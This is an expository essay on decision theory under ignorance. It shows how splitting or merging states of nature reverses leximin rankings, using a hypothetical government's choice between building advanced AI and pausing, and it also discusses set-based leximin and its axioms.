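# How dividing up states and outcomes changes leximin rankings

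## The leximin rule and what it takes as given

Leximin is a rule for choosing between options when one knows the possible outcomes of each but has no probabilities for them. It ranks options by their worst outcomes, breaking ties by the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on. The name is short for "lexicographic maximin". "Lexicographic" means that the rule compares options the way a dictionary orders words, place by place until they differ.

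Two people who agree on every fact about a decision can get opposite rankings from leximin if they list the possible circumstances slightly differently. The example throughout is a choice between building advanced AI now and pausing, where either course might end in human extinction.

### Options, states and outcomes

In a decision under ignorance, the chooser assigns no probabilities to the ways the world might be. Gray's lecture slides, *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*, list three conditions for such a decision: the outcomes vary with the circumstances, one knows the outcome of every action in every circumstance, and one does not know how likely any of the circumstances is. Some writers call these "decisions under uncertainty", but Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, considers that label unfortunate because it seems to cover choices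 in which one does have probabilities.

Decision theorists write such a choice as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state. An option is something one can choose, a state is a way the world might be that the choice does not affect, and an outcome is what an option leads to in a state. As Joyce (2005) explains in *Decision Theory*, the agent chooses only the row, since the state of the world determines the column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the standard example of a stroll with or without an umbrella. Without one, the stroll is very comfortable if it stays dry and miserable if it rains; with one, it is comfortable either way. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, formally defines an option as a function that assigns an outcome to every state on an exhaustive list.

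Every outcome also has a level, which is its place in the ranking from worst to best. Equally bad outcomes share a level. The numbers show only order, so the step from 0 to 1 may be vast and the step from 1 to 2 trivial, or the reverse.

This rules out averaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why with two pairs of outcomes, one at levels 2 and 4 and the other at levels 0 and 5. With equal weights the averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first pair. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, which favours the second pair. Leximin avoids this problem because it uses only comparisons of better and worse. Maskin saw this as an advantage. The usual way to get more than an order out of someone's preferences is to look at how they choose between lotteries, and he found it "perhaps a bit odd" to rely on such probabilistic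 assumptions in a theory meant to do without probabilities.

### From maximin to leximin

The older and simpler rule is maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcome alone. An exercise in a philosophy course, *Reading Assignment 2*, has three options that bring out its trouble:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Option 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

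The worst levels of options 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1 and 0, so maximin ties options 1 and 2 and puts option 3 last, although option 3 is the best option in two of the three states. A cautious person might accept ranking option 3 last. The tie is harder to accept, because option 1 does better than option 2 in state 2 and equally well in states 1 and 3.

Under the principle of strong dominance, an option should rank higher than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Gustafsson defends this principle on the grounds that such an option has at least one advantage over the other and no disadvantage. Maximin violates strong dominance. It satisfies only a weaker principle, which requires an option to rank higher if it is better in every state.

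Leximin fixed this problem. One lists the levels that an option reaches over all the states, sorts them from worst to best, keeps the repeats, and compares the lists place by place. Option 1 becomes (1, 2, 2), option 2 becomes (1, 1, 2) and option 3 becomes (0, 3, 4). The lists for options 1 and 2 both start with 1, but the second entry is 2 for option 1 and 1 for option 2, so option 1 ranks first and option 2 second. Option 3 is still last because its worst level is 0.

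Leximin cannot violate strong dominance, because improving an option's outcome in one state while leaving the others unchanged raises at least one entry in the sorted list and lowers none. Gustafsson cites Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), among other sources, for the leximin rule.

Maskin defines the same ranking without sorting. Option X ranks above option Y if the states can be paired one to one so that X's outcome in some state is better than Y's outcome in the partner state, and every outcome of X worse than that one is paired with an equally bad outcome of Y. In the example, pairing each state with itself meets both conditions. Option 1 beats option 2 in state 2, and option 1's only worse outcome, the 1 in state 3, is paired with a 1.

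Leximin rankings depend on how many states a bad outcome occurs in but, because any pairing will do, not on which states those are. Option 2 ranks below option 1 because it has two 1s and option 1 has only one. This version of the rule is state-by-state leximin, and "leximin" without qualification will refer to it. A different version counts each distinct outcome only once.

### Build or Pause

Now suppose a government must choose between building an advanced AI now (Build) and holding off (Pause). There are three levels, where 0 is human extinction, 1 is survival with severe harm, and 2 is survival with little harm. There are two states.

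S1: an AI built now would be fatal, and a pause would hold.

S2: an AI built now would be survivable, and a rival would evade a pause and build a fatal one.

| | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 1 |
| Pause | 2 | 0 |

Build and Pause both have extinction as their worst outcome, so maximin ties them. Sorted from worst to best, Build is (0, 1) and Pause is (0, 2). Because the worst outcomes are equal, leximin compares the second-worst and ranks Pause above Build. The ranking therefore depends only on what humanity gets if it survives.

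We assume that no other states are possible, which is artificial. If Build can lead to 0 or 1 and Pause to 0 or 2, there are four combinations, and the table omits the states in which both options are fatal or both are survivable. Including them would not change the ranking. Build would be (0, 0, 1, 1) and Pause (0, 0, 2, 2), and Pause would still win because its third-worst outcome is better. Using two states makes the effect of a change easier to see.

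### Why "the pause fails" is not a state

S1 and S2 are worded clumsily so that each state fixes an outcome for every row of the table. Each joins two conditionals, one about Build and one about Pause. A conditional such as "if there were a pause, a rival would evade it" can be true whichever option the government takes. Calling S2 "the pause fails" would be shorter, but it would leave the Build row without an outcome in that state, because a pause can fail only if there is one.

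Other short descriptions do fill every cell, which makes them more dangerous, because the completed table can hide the fact that the choice affects which column comes true. Suppose the columns are "humanity dies" and "humanity survives", with Build giving (0, 1) and Pause giving (0, 2). Strong dominance ranks Pause higher, since it is as good in the first column and better in the second. But the table would be the same if a pause were certain to end in extinction and building almost certain not to.

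*Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*, summarises the flaw he exposed in an argument for nuclear disarmament. The argument takes war and peace as the states. A pacifist may hold that disarming is better if war comes and also better if peace lasts, and conclude that disarming is better. Someone who believes in deterrence can accept both comparisons and still reject the conclusion, because arming may make war less likely. Joyce has a starker case, in which a man who must drive home from a party considers two states, accident and no accident. Drinking gives him −100 if there is an accident and 1 if there is not, while abstaining gives him −101 and 0. Drinking is better in both states, yet it is plainly the wrong choice. Leximin also favours drinking, because its worst outcome, −100, is better than the worst outcome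 of abstaining, −101.

The remedy is to redescribe the states so that the agent's choice does not affect them. Smoking affects how long a smoker will live, so when she wonders whether to quit, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replaces states about her lifespan with states about how her body is disposed to react to smoking. David Lewis generalized this in a definition quoted in *Objects of revealed preference*, where a state is a fully specific proposition about how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. S1 and S2 are rough propositions of this kind.

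Jeffrey stated the missing premise in terms of probability, saying that the argument from dominance is sound if each state is equally probable whichever act one performs. A decision under ignorance has no such probabilities, so the requirement has to take Joyce's causal form, that the agent does not believe she can influence which state obtains. Meeting this requirement turns the states into claims about what would happen under options the agent may never take. Such claims are hard to check and easy to divide up in more than one way.

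### Extinction at the bottom

In the debate about AI, the usual reason for letting the worst case decide is the size of the possible loss. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the release of a powerful new AI model to a taxi driver's offer to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He argues that in both cases the potential harm is many orders of magnitude greater than the benefit, and that with AI, eight billion lives are at stake and nobody has reliable estimates of the probability. Other writers add the loss of all future generations. Häggström has some sympathy with that argument but now considers it an impractical detour, because he thinks the deaths of people now alive are reason enough.

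He does not endorse a worst-case rule, though, and a one-in-10<sup>30</sup> chance of ending civilisation would not trouble him. He also reports the view of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction he would accept from continued AI development, is 2%. Aaronson would accept this risk because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Leximin allows no such threshold, because under it any possibility of extinction counts, however remote.

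Everyday behaviour seems to support Aaronson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they have dropped, and so accept a tiny risk of death for a small gain. Someone following leximin would not cross. This is a good objection to leximin as a general guide to life, but a weaker one to leximin under ignorance, because everyone has a fair idea of how rarely crossing a street kills. How far this objection applies to AI therefore depends largely on whether anyone has usable probabilities for it. Häggström himself puts the current risk in the double-digit percentages, and a person who trusts a figure like that is not deciding under ignorance.

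Placing extinction at the bottom of the scale is also an assumption. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers four futures, the worst of which is one where humanity survives for a billion years and most people live in unremitting pain. He argues that a decision theory that gives extra weight to worst cases may then favour hastening extinction over preventing it. Many readers will take this result as a reason to reject one of the assumptions behind it. His theory uses probabilities and leximin does not, but the same point applies. If the base table had a level below 0 that only one of the two options could lead to, leximin would rank that option last, whatever its other outcomes.

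### One state, one outcome

The base table also assumes that there are two states, and that the two 0s belong together. Maskin remarks that there are many ways to describe nature, so many lists of states could fit the same world. If we divide S2 according to which of two rivals would evade the pause, the table has three columns instead of two, and leximin ranks Build above Pause. Gustafsson explains why we need to settle what counts as one state. If a ranking depends on the division into states, and the division is arbitrary, the ranking is arbitrary too.

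There is a similar difficulty with the 0s, because it is unclear what counts as one outcome. Joyce requires the description of an outcome to settle everything the agent cares about for its own sake. Someone might care whether humanity dies from an AI that her own government built or from one that a rival built during her government's pause. For her, the two extinctions would be different outcomes, possibly at different levels.

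## What splitting or merging a state does to the ranking

In state S2 of the base table, a rival would evade a pause and build a fatal AI. That rival could be a foreign government or a laboratory that nobody knows about, and an analyst might list the two separately because different measures would stop them. Assuming only one of them would get there first, S2 splits into S2a for the foreign government and S2b for the hidden laboratory. In both states, an AI built now would still be survivable.

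| | S1 | S2a | S2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pause | 2 | 0 | 0 |

From worst to best, Build is now (0, 1, 1) and Pause is (0, 0, 2). Both lists start with 0, but the second entry is 1 for Build and 0 for Pause, so leximin ranks Build above Pause, the reverse of its ranking with two states. Nobody has learned anything about AI or rivals, and each option still leads to the same outcome in the same circumstances.

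A colleague may reply that S1 should be split too, because an AI built now might kill everyone with an engineered disease or by taking control of weapons. Splitting S1 into S1a and S1b makes Build (0, 0, 1, 1) and Pause (0, 0, 2, 2). The first two entries match, but the third is 1 for Build and 2 for Pause, so leximin ranks Pause above Build again.

The two analysts can keep splitting states like this indefinitely. If they divide S1 into *a* states and S2 into *b* states, Build has *a* entries of 0 and *b* entries of 1, while Pause has *b* entries of 0 and *a* entries of 2. The option with fewer 0s ranks higher, which is Build if *b* is larger than *a* and Pause if *a* is larger than *b*. If the two numbers are equal, Pause ranks higher because its next entry is 2 and Build's is 1. So it matters only when *a* equals *b* that humanity does better if it survives a pause than if it survives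 an AI built now.

Merging has the opposite effect. If an analyst starts from the three-state table and decides that the rival's identity is irrelevant, she will merge S2a and S2b, and Pause will overtake Build. She cannot merge S1 with S2, because Build ends in extinction in S1 and in survival in S2, so Build would have no definite outcome in the merged state. She can merge two states without changing what the options lead to only if the states are duplicates, meaning that every available option has the same outcome in both.

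Invariance to splitting requires that such changes never affect the ranking. Maskin thought it captured the idea of complete ignorance better than any other property on his list. Congar and Merlin (2009), in *A Characterization of the Maximin Rule in the Context of Voting*, call it the "hallmark axiom" of the literature on the subject. Maximin meets the requirement, since an option's worst outcome stays the same however many columns it fills. Leximin violates it, as Gustafsson notes and the three tables for Build and Pause show.

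### Counting the worst states

A general rule explains these reversals. Leximin ranks two options, X and Y, over the same *n* states by the lowest level that they yield in different numbers of states. The option that yields that level in fewer states ranks higher. If there is no such level, the options tie.

To prove this, let *m* be that lowest level, and suppose that X has *p* states at level *m* and Y has *q*, with *p* smaller than *q*. The counts agree below *m*, so the two sorted lists begin with the same *k* entries, all below *m*. The next *p* entries are *m* in both lists. X has no more states at level *m*, so its entry at place *k* + *p* + 1 is higher than *m*. (It has such an entry because both lists have *n* places.) Y has at least one more state at level *m*, so its entry there is *m*. This is the first place where the lists differ, and X has the better entry. If the counts agree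 at every level, the sorted lists are identical and leximin ties the options.

Leximin compares how many states each option has at the lowest level either one reaches. The option with fewer ranks higher, and if the numbers are equal, the comparison moves up to the next level. If the options have different worst levels, only one of them has any states at the lowest level, so leximin agrees with maximin. In the base table, each option has one 0, so the comparison moves up to level 1. Build has one state at that level and Pause has none, so Pause ranks higher. With three states, Build has one 0 and Pause has two, so Build ranks higher.

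By the same rule, splitting a state can help only the option that does better in that state. Dividing a state into *k* parts adds *k* − 1 to X's count at the level X reaches there, and *k* − 1 to Y's count at the level Y reaches. If Y does better, X's extra entries are at the lower level, which leximin compares first, so they can only hurt X. Dividing S2 therefore helps Build, and dividing S1 helps Pause. Under leximin, an expert on treaty evasion who lists every way of getting round a pause strengthens the case for Build, even if she doesn't mean to, while a colleague who lists the ways a new AI could kill people strengthens the case for Pause.

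### The equal-probability reading

If each of the *n* listed states has probability 1/*n*, an option's chance of ending at its worst level is the number of states at that level divided by *n*. So when options share their worst level, leximin's first step gives the same result as minimising the chance of that level under these probabilities. In the base table, the chance of extinction is 1/2 under either option. Splitting S2 in two makes it 1/3 under Build and 2/3 under Pause. Splitting the other state in two as well returns it to 1/2 under both.

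One can even write the whole rule as an average. Let extinction cost 25 points, survival with severe harm 5 and survival with little harm 1, and let the option with the lower average cost over the listed states rank higher:

| States | Build | Pause | Higher-ranked option |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, S2 | 15 | 13 | Pause |
| S1, S2a, S2b | 11.7 | 17 | Build |
| S1a, S1b, S2a, S2b | 15 | 13 | Pause |

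The rankings match leximin's because each level is penalised five times as heavily as the one above it, and none of these tables has more than four states. No improvement at the higher levels can then make up for one extra state at a lower level. A longer list of states would need a steeper scale. In *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, Fargier and Sabbadin (2003) also connect leximin to expected utility, but they started by trying to repair decision rules that use only comparisons of better and worse. They arrived at special kinds of expected utility that generalise leximin.

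Decision theorists have long known that if every state gets equal probability, those probabilities depend on how the states are divided. The Laplace rule assigns equal probabilities and ranks options by expected utility, so splitting a state can reverse its ranking. In Gustafsson's example, one option has utilities 8 and 2 in two states and the other has 1 and 7, so their averages are 5 and 4. Splitting the second state in two changes the averages to 4 and 5, and the second option now ranks higher. Leximin ranks the first option higher before and after the split, because that option's worst outcome is 2 and the other's is 1.

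Splitting a state reverses the ranking of Build and Pause more readily under leximin than under the Laplace rule. Marchant's lecture slides, *Decision under complete uncertainty*, use a table of the same form, whose states are that Hillary Clinton wins an election and that she does not. He then divides "not Hillary Clinton" into "other Democrat" and "no Democrat". Replacing his outcomes with the levels of the base table gives the two-state and three-state tables for Build and Pause. Under the Laplace rule, the split puts Build above Pause only if severe harm lies more than halfway up the scale from extinction to little harm. Someone who thinks severe harm is nearly as bad as extinction would therefore rank Pause higher in both tables. Leximin uses no distances between levels, so the split reverses its ranking wherever severe harm lies between extinction and little harm.

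### Splits that change nothing

Two of the properties Maskin lists describe harmless splits. One is property 14, independence of non-discriminating states, which requires that adding states in which the options are equally good should not affect the choice between them. Leximin has this property because such a state adds one to both options' counts at the same level, so the difference between the counts stays the same.

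The base table leaves out the state in which both options are fatal. Adding that state and dividing it by cause of death, by year and by the country where the AI was built would create hundreds of extra columns without changing the ranking. Dividing the state in which both options are survivable would not change the ranking either, although Build reaches level 1 there and Pause reaches level 2. Leximin first compares the number of 0s, which are the fatal outcomes. If those numbers differ, they decide the ranking, and if they are equal, Pause already ranks higher because it has no states at level 1.

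Maximin lacks property 14. Suppose there is only one state, in which X reaches level 1 and Y reaches level 2. Maximin and leximin both rank Y higher. If we add a state in which both options reach level 0, maximin ties them, while leximin still ranks Y higher. So duplicating a state can change leximin's ranking but not maximin's, and adding a state in which the options do equally well can change maximin's ranking but not leximin's.

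Maskin's property 13 is a weakened form of invariance to splitting. It requires only that a split not change the choice when no two options share a level, even in different states. Leximin has this property because if X and Y share no level, their worst levels differ, and no split changes an option's worst level. Gustafsson's table with utilities 8, 2, 1 and 7 meets the condition, which is why leximin's ranking stayed the same there. The base table does not, since Build reaches level 0 in S1 and Pause reaches it in S2. The condition is stricter than necessary for leximin. If the worst levels differ, no split changes the ranking, even if the options share all the higher levels.

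Maskin uses property 13 in his proof that leximin is the only rule with certain attractive features. He requires the rule to produce an ordering, respect strong dominance, ignore the labels of the states, use only the order of outcomes and satisfy property 14. He also requires weak pessimism, which means that the chooser sometimes picks an option whose best outcome is worse than the best outcome of an option she rejects. If there are infinitely many levels, leximin is the only rule that meets all these conditions, and Maskin needs no condition about splitting.

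The base table has only three levels, too few for the proof to work. Maskin gives a rival rule for that case. In the notation of the base table, it agrees with leximin except that it ranks (0, 2, 2) above (1, 1, 1), and does the same for any pair of options that differs from this one only by matched outcomes. The rule therefore lets two good outcomes make up for a bad one. The two states in which the first option reaches level 2 are duplicates, because the second option has a 1 in both. Merging them changes the lists to (0, 2) and (1, 1), so the exception no longer applies and the second option ranks higher. The options share no level, so property 13 forbids this reversal. Once Maskin adds the property to his list, leximin is again the only rule left, however few levels there are.

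### One state in a hundred

Maximin ignores how many states lead to disaster, which is a common complaint about worst-case rules. Leximin also ignores this number when the worst levels differ, but not when they are equal.

Suppose there are 100 states and three levels, where 0 is extinction, 1 is a catastrophe that only a few thousand people survive, and 2 is safety. Option A leads to extinction in one state and to safety in the other 99. Option B leads to the catastrophe in 99 states and to safety in one. Leximin ranks B above A because only A has a state at level 0. If the states are equally likely, choosing B means accepting a 99% chance of the catastrophe to avoid a 1% chance of extinction.

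crazy88 (2013), in *Decision Theory FAQ*, has a milder example with two states. One act pays $1 or $10,001.01, and the other pays $1.01 either way. Leximin favours the certain $1.01, although most people would risk a cent for the chance of an extra $10,000. If we divided the lucrative state into a million states, the result would be the same, because the acts share no level.

Marchant calls this a weakness of a whole family of rules. He compares an option with possible outcomes 1 and 1,000,000 to one with possible outcomes 0 and a thousand different values from 900,000 to 900,999. Maximin and leximin both favour the first option because 1 is better than 0, even though its outcomes average about 500,000 and the second option's average about 900,000. Marchant's version of leximin counts each different outcome once, but state-by-state leximin gives the same ranking here. The ranking would stay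 the same even if the first option's outcome were 1 in all but one of 1,001 states, because its worst outcome would still be better than the second option's.

This changes when the worst levels tie. Suppose option C leads to extinction in one state and to the catastrophe in the other 99, while option D leads to extinction in two states and to safety in the other 98. Leximin ranks C above D because D has one more state at level 0, which outweighs everything that happens in the other states. So the rule does take into account how many states lead to extinction.

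Small changes in how someone classifies outcomes can therefore have large effects on the ranking. If the chooser between A and B comes to regard a few thousand survivors as no better than extinction, both options have the same worst level. A reaches it in one state and B in 99, so leximin now ranks A higher. Those 99 states made no difference before, because the catastrophe counted as slightly better than extinction.

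Congar and Merlin describe two voting rules that treat the worst case differently. Maximin ranks candidates by the lowest place any voter gives them, and antiplurality elects the candidate with the fewest last places. In their example with five voters, four put *d* last and one puts *c* last, so maximin ties *c* and *d*, and antiplurality ranks *c* higher. If four more voters join with the same preferences as the one who put *c* last, *c* has five last places and *d* has four. Antiplurality now ranks *d* higher, while maximin still ties them. Leximin works like antiplurality whenever two options share their worst level.

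Congar and Merlin think that ignoring duplicate voters makes sense for some purposes, such as finding a compromise, or weighing expert opinions when the range of disagreement matters more than the number of experts on each side. In an ordinary election, most people would want to count the voters, which is easy because each voter is one person and can't be split, whereas states have no such natural unit.

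### Why a count of states is not a likelihood

The number of bad states does not measure, even roughly, how likely the bad outcome is, although leximin's first step gives the same result as equal probabilities. The probability that a rival evades a pause is the probability that a foreign government does so first plus the probability that a hidden laboratory does, so listing these as separate states leaves the total unchanged. If every state is instead given the same probability, the split raises the total from 1/2 to 2/3, and further splits can bring it as close to 1 as the analyst likes.

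The same thing happens in more familiar cases. crazy88 quotes an example by the philosopher Martin Peterson about a traveller who knows nothing about the weather at her destination. If she lists rain and no rain, the probability of a dry trip is 1/2. If she lists heavy rain, moderate rain and no rain, the probability is 1/3.

A longer list of states can look more objective without being so. For a trip from Brussels by train or car, Marchant lists ten events that could affect the travel time, including fog, a flat tyre and a railway strike. Each may or may not occur, which gives 1,024 combinations, and he takes these as the states. Half of them include a railway strike, so if all the states were equally probable, a strike would have a probability of 1/2, and so would a flat tyre. That figure comes entirely from how the list is built. Adding an eleventh event would double the number of states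 without giving the traveller any information about the other ten.

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. Someone completely ignorant about an outcome should have the same degree of belief in it as in each of the parts it can be divided into, so S2, S2a and S2b all get the same degree. Probabilities can be equal in this way only if all three are zero, because the probabilities of S2a and S2b must add up to that of S2. If S1 also had probability zero, the probabilities in the base table would add up to 0 instead of 1.

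Other theorists represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions. In *The ignorant observer*, Gajdos and Kandil (2008) consider an observer who judges a society without knowing which of its members she is, and they represent her ignorance as the set of all possible distributions over individuals. If we apply this idea to the base table, S1 can have any probability *p* from 0 to 1. The chance of extinction is *p* under Build and 1 − *p* under Pause, and since nothing narrows *p* down, neither option is safer. Dividing S2 into S2a and S2b does not change this. Build has fewer 0s than Pause in the three-state table only because we divided S2, which is no evidence about rivals.

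### The defence from ignorance and the critics' answer

A defender of worst-case rules can use these points against the example with 100 states. Giving up 99 safe states to avoid one fatal one looks absurd only if the states are about equally likely. Under real ignorance, nobody has grounds for thinking they are, and the fatal state might be almost certain. crazy88 mentions a related argument by advocates of leximin, that the chooser does not know what will happen but does know the worst that can happen under each option, and so has something definite to go on.

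This is a reasonable defence of maximin, and of leximin where the worst levels differ, but not of leximin where they tie. In the three-state table, leximin ranks Build above Pause only because Pause has two fatal states and Build has one, and the defender has just argued that such counts don't matter. Gustafsson reports that the game theorist Ken Binmore made a similar complaint about the Laplace rule. Binmore asked why, if we are completely ignorant about the states, we should accept that duplicated states correspond to different states with equal probabilities.

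Gustafsson offers a partial reply in a footnote about a different principle. If one option has outcomes 2 and 1 in two states and another has 1 and 2, maximin and the other main rivals of the Laplace rule rank them equally. Someone who had probabilities would be indifferent between them only if she thought the states equally likely. So a rule can require people to act as if the states were equally probable in one table without requiring it in general. Leximin is such a rule, since the 100-state comparison of A and B shows that it does not follow equal probabilities everywhere. This answers the charge that leximin amounts to a probability estimate, but it does not explain why the number of columns should affect the ranking.

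The critics go further and deny that anyone is ever in real ignorance. As crazy88 explains, a Bayesian always assigns some prior probability to an event, and so never faces a decision under ignorance. Schwarz takes this view in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, but allows that the probabilities may be vague. He thinks rules for ignorance are still worth studying, because the fact that they are all terrible explains why any minimally rational agent can assign probabilities.

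In his example against maximin, two people find a plastic bag in a park. One offers to pay the other a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with the letters "R.H.S." on it in green ink, in which case the other owes her a penny. Maximin and leximin both recommend refusing, since losing a penny is worse than the worst outcome of refusing. Dividing the favourable state into more states doesn't change this.

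Schwarz gives a second example, in which someone has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and must choose between £1 if the next raven is black and £1 if it is not. There are more ways of not being black than of being black, so if each is listed as a separate state, the Laplace rule recommends betting against black. Schwarz uses this case against Gustafsson's suggestion for how to divide states, but it works against leximin too. Both bets have £0 as their worst outcome. If the states are black, white and brown, the bet on black pays nothing in two states and the bet against it pays nothing in one, so leximin favours the bet against black.

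A defender can answer, as with crossing a street for $10, that neither chooser is really ignorant. Schwarz would agree, since he thinks there is always something to go on. But his argument is weak. If every rule for choosing under ignorance is bad, probabilities would be very useful, but it does not follow that everyone has probabilities worth relying on, since some choices may have no good method.

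Some critics accept that the chooser has no information but still recommend equal probabilities. Sinn (1980) observes that the usual advice, to form subjective probabilities and maximise expected utility, does not tell the chooser which probabilities to form. He argues that under complete ignorance it is wise to give each of *n* states the probability 1/*n*. Equal probabilities would justify leximin's first step as a way of minimising the chance of catastrophe, but they would not justify leximin as a whole. Anyone who accepts them will also want to use them when the worst levels differ, and will then choose A over B. Sinn's advice also leaves open which list of states to use. Schwarz adds that such a rule is no longer a rule for ignorance, because it tells people to adopt degrees of belief and act on them.

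There is therefore little reason to count states. A government that has probabilities for S1 and S2 should use them, which makes the number of columns in the table irrelevant, and a government without probabilities learns nothing from that number. The best remaining argument for counting is an indirect one from Gustafsson, who proves that invariance to splitting is incompatible with strong dominance and a few other plausible conditions, so a rule that never counts duplicates must violate at least one of them. Anyone who still wants to compare outcomes place by place without counting states can try listing each different outcome only once.

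## Leximin applied to sets of outcomes

Set-based leximin describes an option only by the set of outcomes it might have. Build might lead to extinction or to survival with severe harm, so its set is {0, 1}. The set for Pause is {0, 2}. Both have the same worst outcome, but the second-worst is 2 for Pause and 1 for Build, so Pause ranks higher. Dividing S2 into more states changes neither set, because each outcome appears once however many states lead to it. Both analysts would therefore rank Pause above Build, no matter how they split the states.

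Pattanaik and Peleg (1984), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of the Lexicographic Maximin Extension of an Ordering*, worked out leximin for sets of outcomes. One of their reasons for leaving out states is that any list of them is somewhat arbitrary. If a farmer may get anywhere from 5 to 40 inches of rain, there are no natural dividing lines between inadequate, adequate and excessive rain. They also point out that a full list can be too long to use. When a small committee picks a shortlist for a large electorate, a member could in principle list every way the electorate might vote, but she may reasonably consider only who could win from each shortlist.

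### The rule and its axioms

To compare two sets, leximin sorts the outcomes in each from worst to best and compares the lists place by place. The sets may differ in size, so one list can run out before any difference appears. Pattanaik and Peleg fill the empty places with a value below every outcome, so the longer list then ranks higher. An option that might lead to either extinction (0) or severe harm (1) therefore ranks above one that is certain to lead to extinction, because {0, 1} ranks above {0}.

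As an exception, two sets tie if all the outcomes in both are equally good. Without this exception, an option that could end in either of two equally bad kinds of extinction would rank above an option that could end in only one of them, because its list is longer.

Pattanaik and Peleg prove that this is the only complete and transitive ranking of sets that satisfies five axioms, provided that there are at least four levels:

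- **Gärdenfors principle:** Adding an outcome to a set improves the set if the outcome is at least as good as everything in it and better than something in it. Adding an outcome worsens the set if it is at least as bad as everything in it and worse than something in it. If the new outcome and all the old ones are equally good, the new set ties with the old one.
- **Extension:** If set A ranks above set B, it still does after one adds to both a new outcome that is no better than anything in either.
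- **Strong Fishburn monotonicity:** If no outcome in A is exactly as good as any outcome in B, adding the same new outcome to both sets leaves their ranking as it was.
- **Neutrality:** The ranking of A and B depends only on how the outcomes in A compare with the outcomes in B.
- **Union:** If a certain outcome ranks above B and above C, it ranks above the set that combines B and C.

Together, these imply that getting a middling outcome for certain always ranks above a gamble between a better one and a worse one, though none of them is explicitly about caution. Suppose there are four levels, 0 to 3. The Gärdenfors principle puts {1} above {0}, and monotonicity lets us add 3 to both, so {1, 3} ranks above {0, 3}. The Gärdenfors principle also puts {3} above {2, 3}, and Extension lets us add 0 to both, so {0, 3} ranks above {0, 2, 3}. Therefore {1, 3} ranks above {0, 2, 3}. Monotonicity works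 in both directions, so we can remove 3 from each set, which leaves {1} above {0, 2}. Neutrality extends the result to any three levels.

Leximin's pessimism comes from Extension, which lets us disregard an outcome at the bottom of both sets. Pattanaik and Peleg also state a mirror-image axiom, which lets us disregard an outcome at the top of both. When no two outcomes are equally good, Union follows from the other four axioms, and replacing Extension with its mirror image gives leximax, the rule that compares the best outcomes first. The other axioms alone therefore give no reason to prefer leximin to leximax.

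The proof needs the fourth level. With only the three levels in the base table and one outcome at each, a rule that ranks {0, 2} above {1} but otherwise agrees with set-based leximin also satisfies all five axioms. Both rules rank Pause above Build.

A simpler alternative to Extension and monotonicity is a single axiom requiring that adding the same new outcome to two sets never reverse their ranking. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), reproduces Kannai and Peleg's proof that no complete and transitive ranking satisfies both this axiom and the Gärdenfors principle when there are six or more outcomes. Set-based leximin violates the axiom when one list runs out before the other. For example, it ranks {0, 1} above {0}, but if we add 2 to both, it ranks {0, 1, 2} below {0, 2}.

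### What a set leaves out

Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, distinguish two situations that other writers often treat as one. Under "strict uncertainty" the chooser has a list of states but no idea which is more plausible. Under "complete ignorance" she has no list of states and knows only which consequences each action could have. In these terms, the base table is a case of strict uncertainty.

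Their example has four consequences, A, B, C and D, from best to worst. One action gives A in the first state and C in the second, while the other gives B in the first and D in the second, so the first action is better in both states. If the states are left out, the chooser knows only that the first action leads to A or C and the second to B or D. The first might give C when the second would have given B, so she can no longer argue that it is better in every state.

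Ben Larbi and colleagues recommend sets for choosers who cannot envision the states at all, and they hold that a model should suit the information available. This counts against using sets for Build and Pause, because a government that can tell S2a from S2b has information that sets leave out. Suppose this government considers two ways of strengthening the pause, neither of which would affect the hidden laboratory. Inspections would stop the foreign government's project. Sanctions would limit it to a weaker AI, which humanity would survive with severe harm.

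| | S1 | S2a | S2b | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2 | 0 | 0 | {0, 2} |
| Pause with inspections | 2 | 2 | 0 | {0, 2} |
| Pause with sanctions | 2 | 1 | 0 | {0, 1, 2} |

Pause with inspections removes one way extinction could happen and is never worse than Pause, but set-based leximin ranks the two equally. Pattanaik and Peleg acknowledge this problem, using a table with the rows (0, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 2).

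Set-based leximin does worse with sanctions, ranking Pause with sanctions below Pause. The sorted lists are (0, 1, 2) with sanctions and (0, 2) without, and the second entry is lower with sanctions (1 against 2). A government that followed the rule would decline to turn a fatal state into a survivable one because doing so adds severe harm to the list of possible outcomes. State-by-state leximin ranks inspections first, sanctions second and the plain pause last, as strong dominance requires.

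Someone who knew only the sets might not find it strange to rank {0, 2} above {0, 1, 2}. Vrijdags and Marchant (2015), in *From Uniform Expected Utility to Uniform Rank-Dependent Utility*, describe an earlier experiment in which people chose between sets of money prizes. Only 38% preferred the set {€20, €2, €1} to {€20, €1}, so most people chose as set-based leximin would. They had no states to compare, and the extra poor prize may well have made the €20 seem less likely. The government, however, can see that severe harm would replace extinction without changing the chance of the good outcome.

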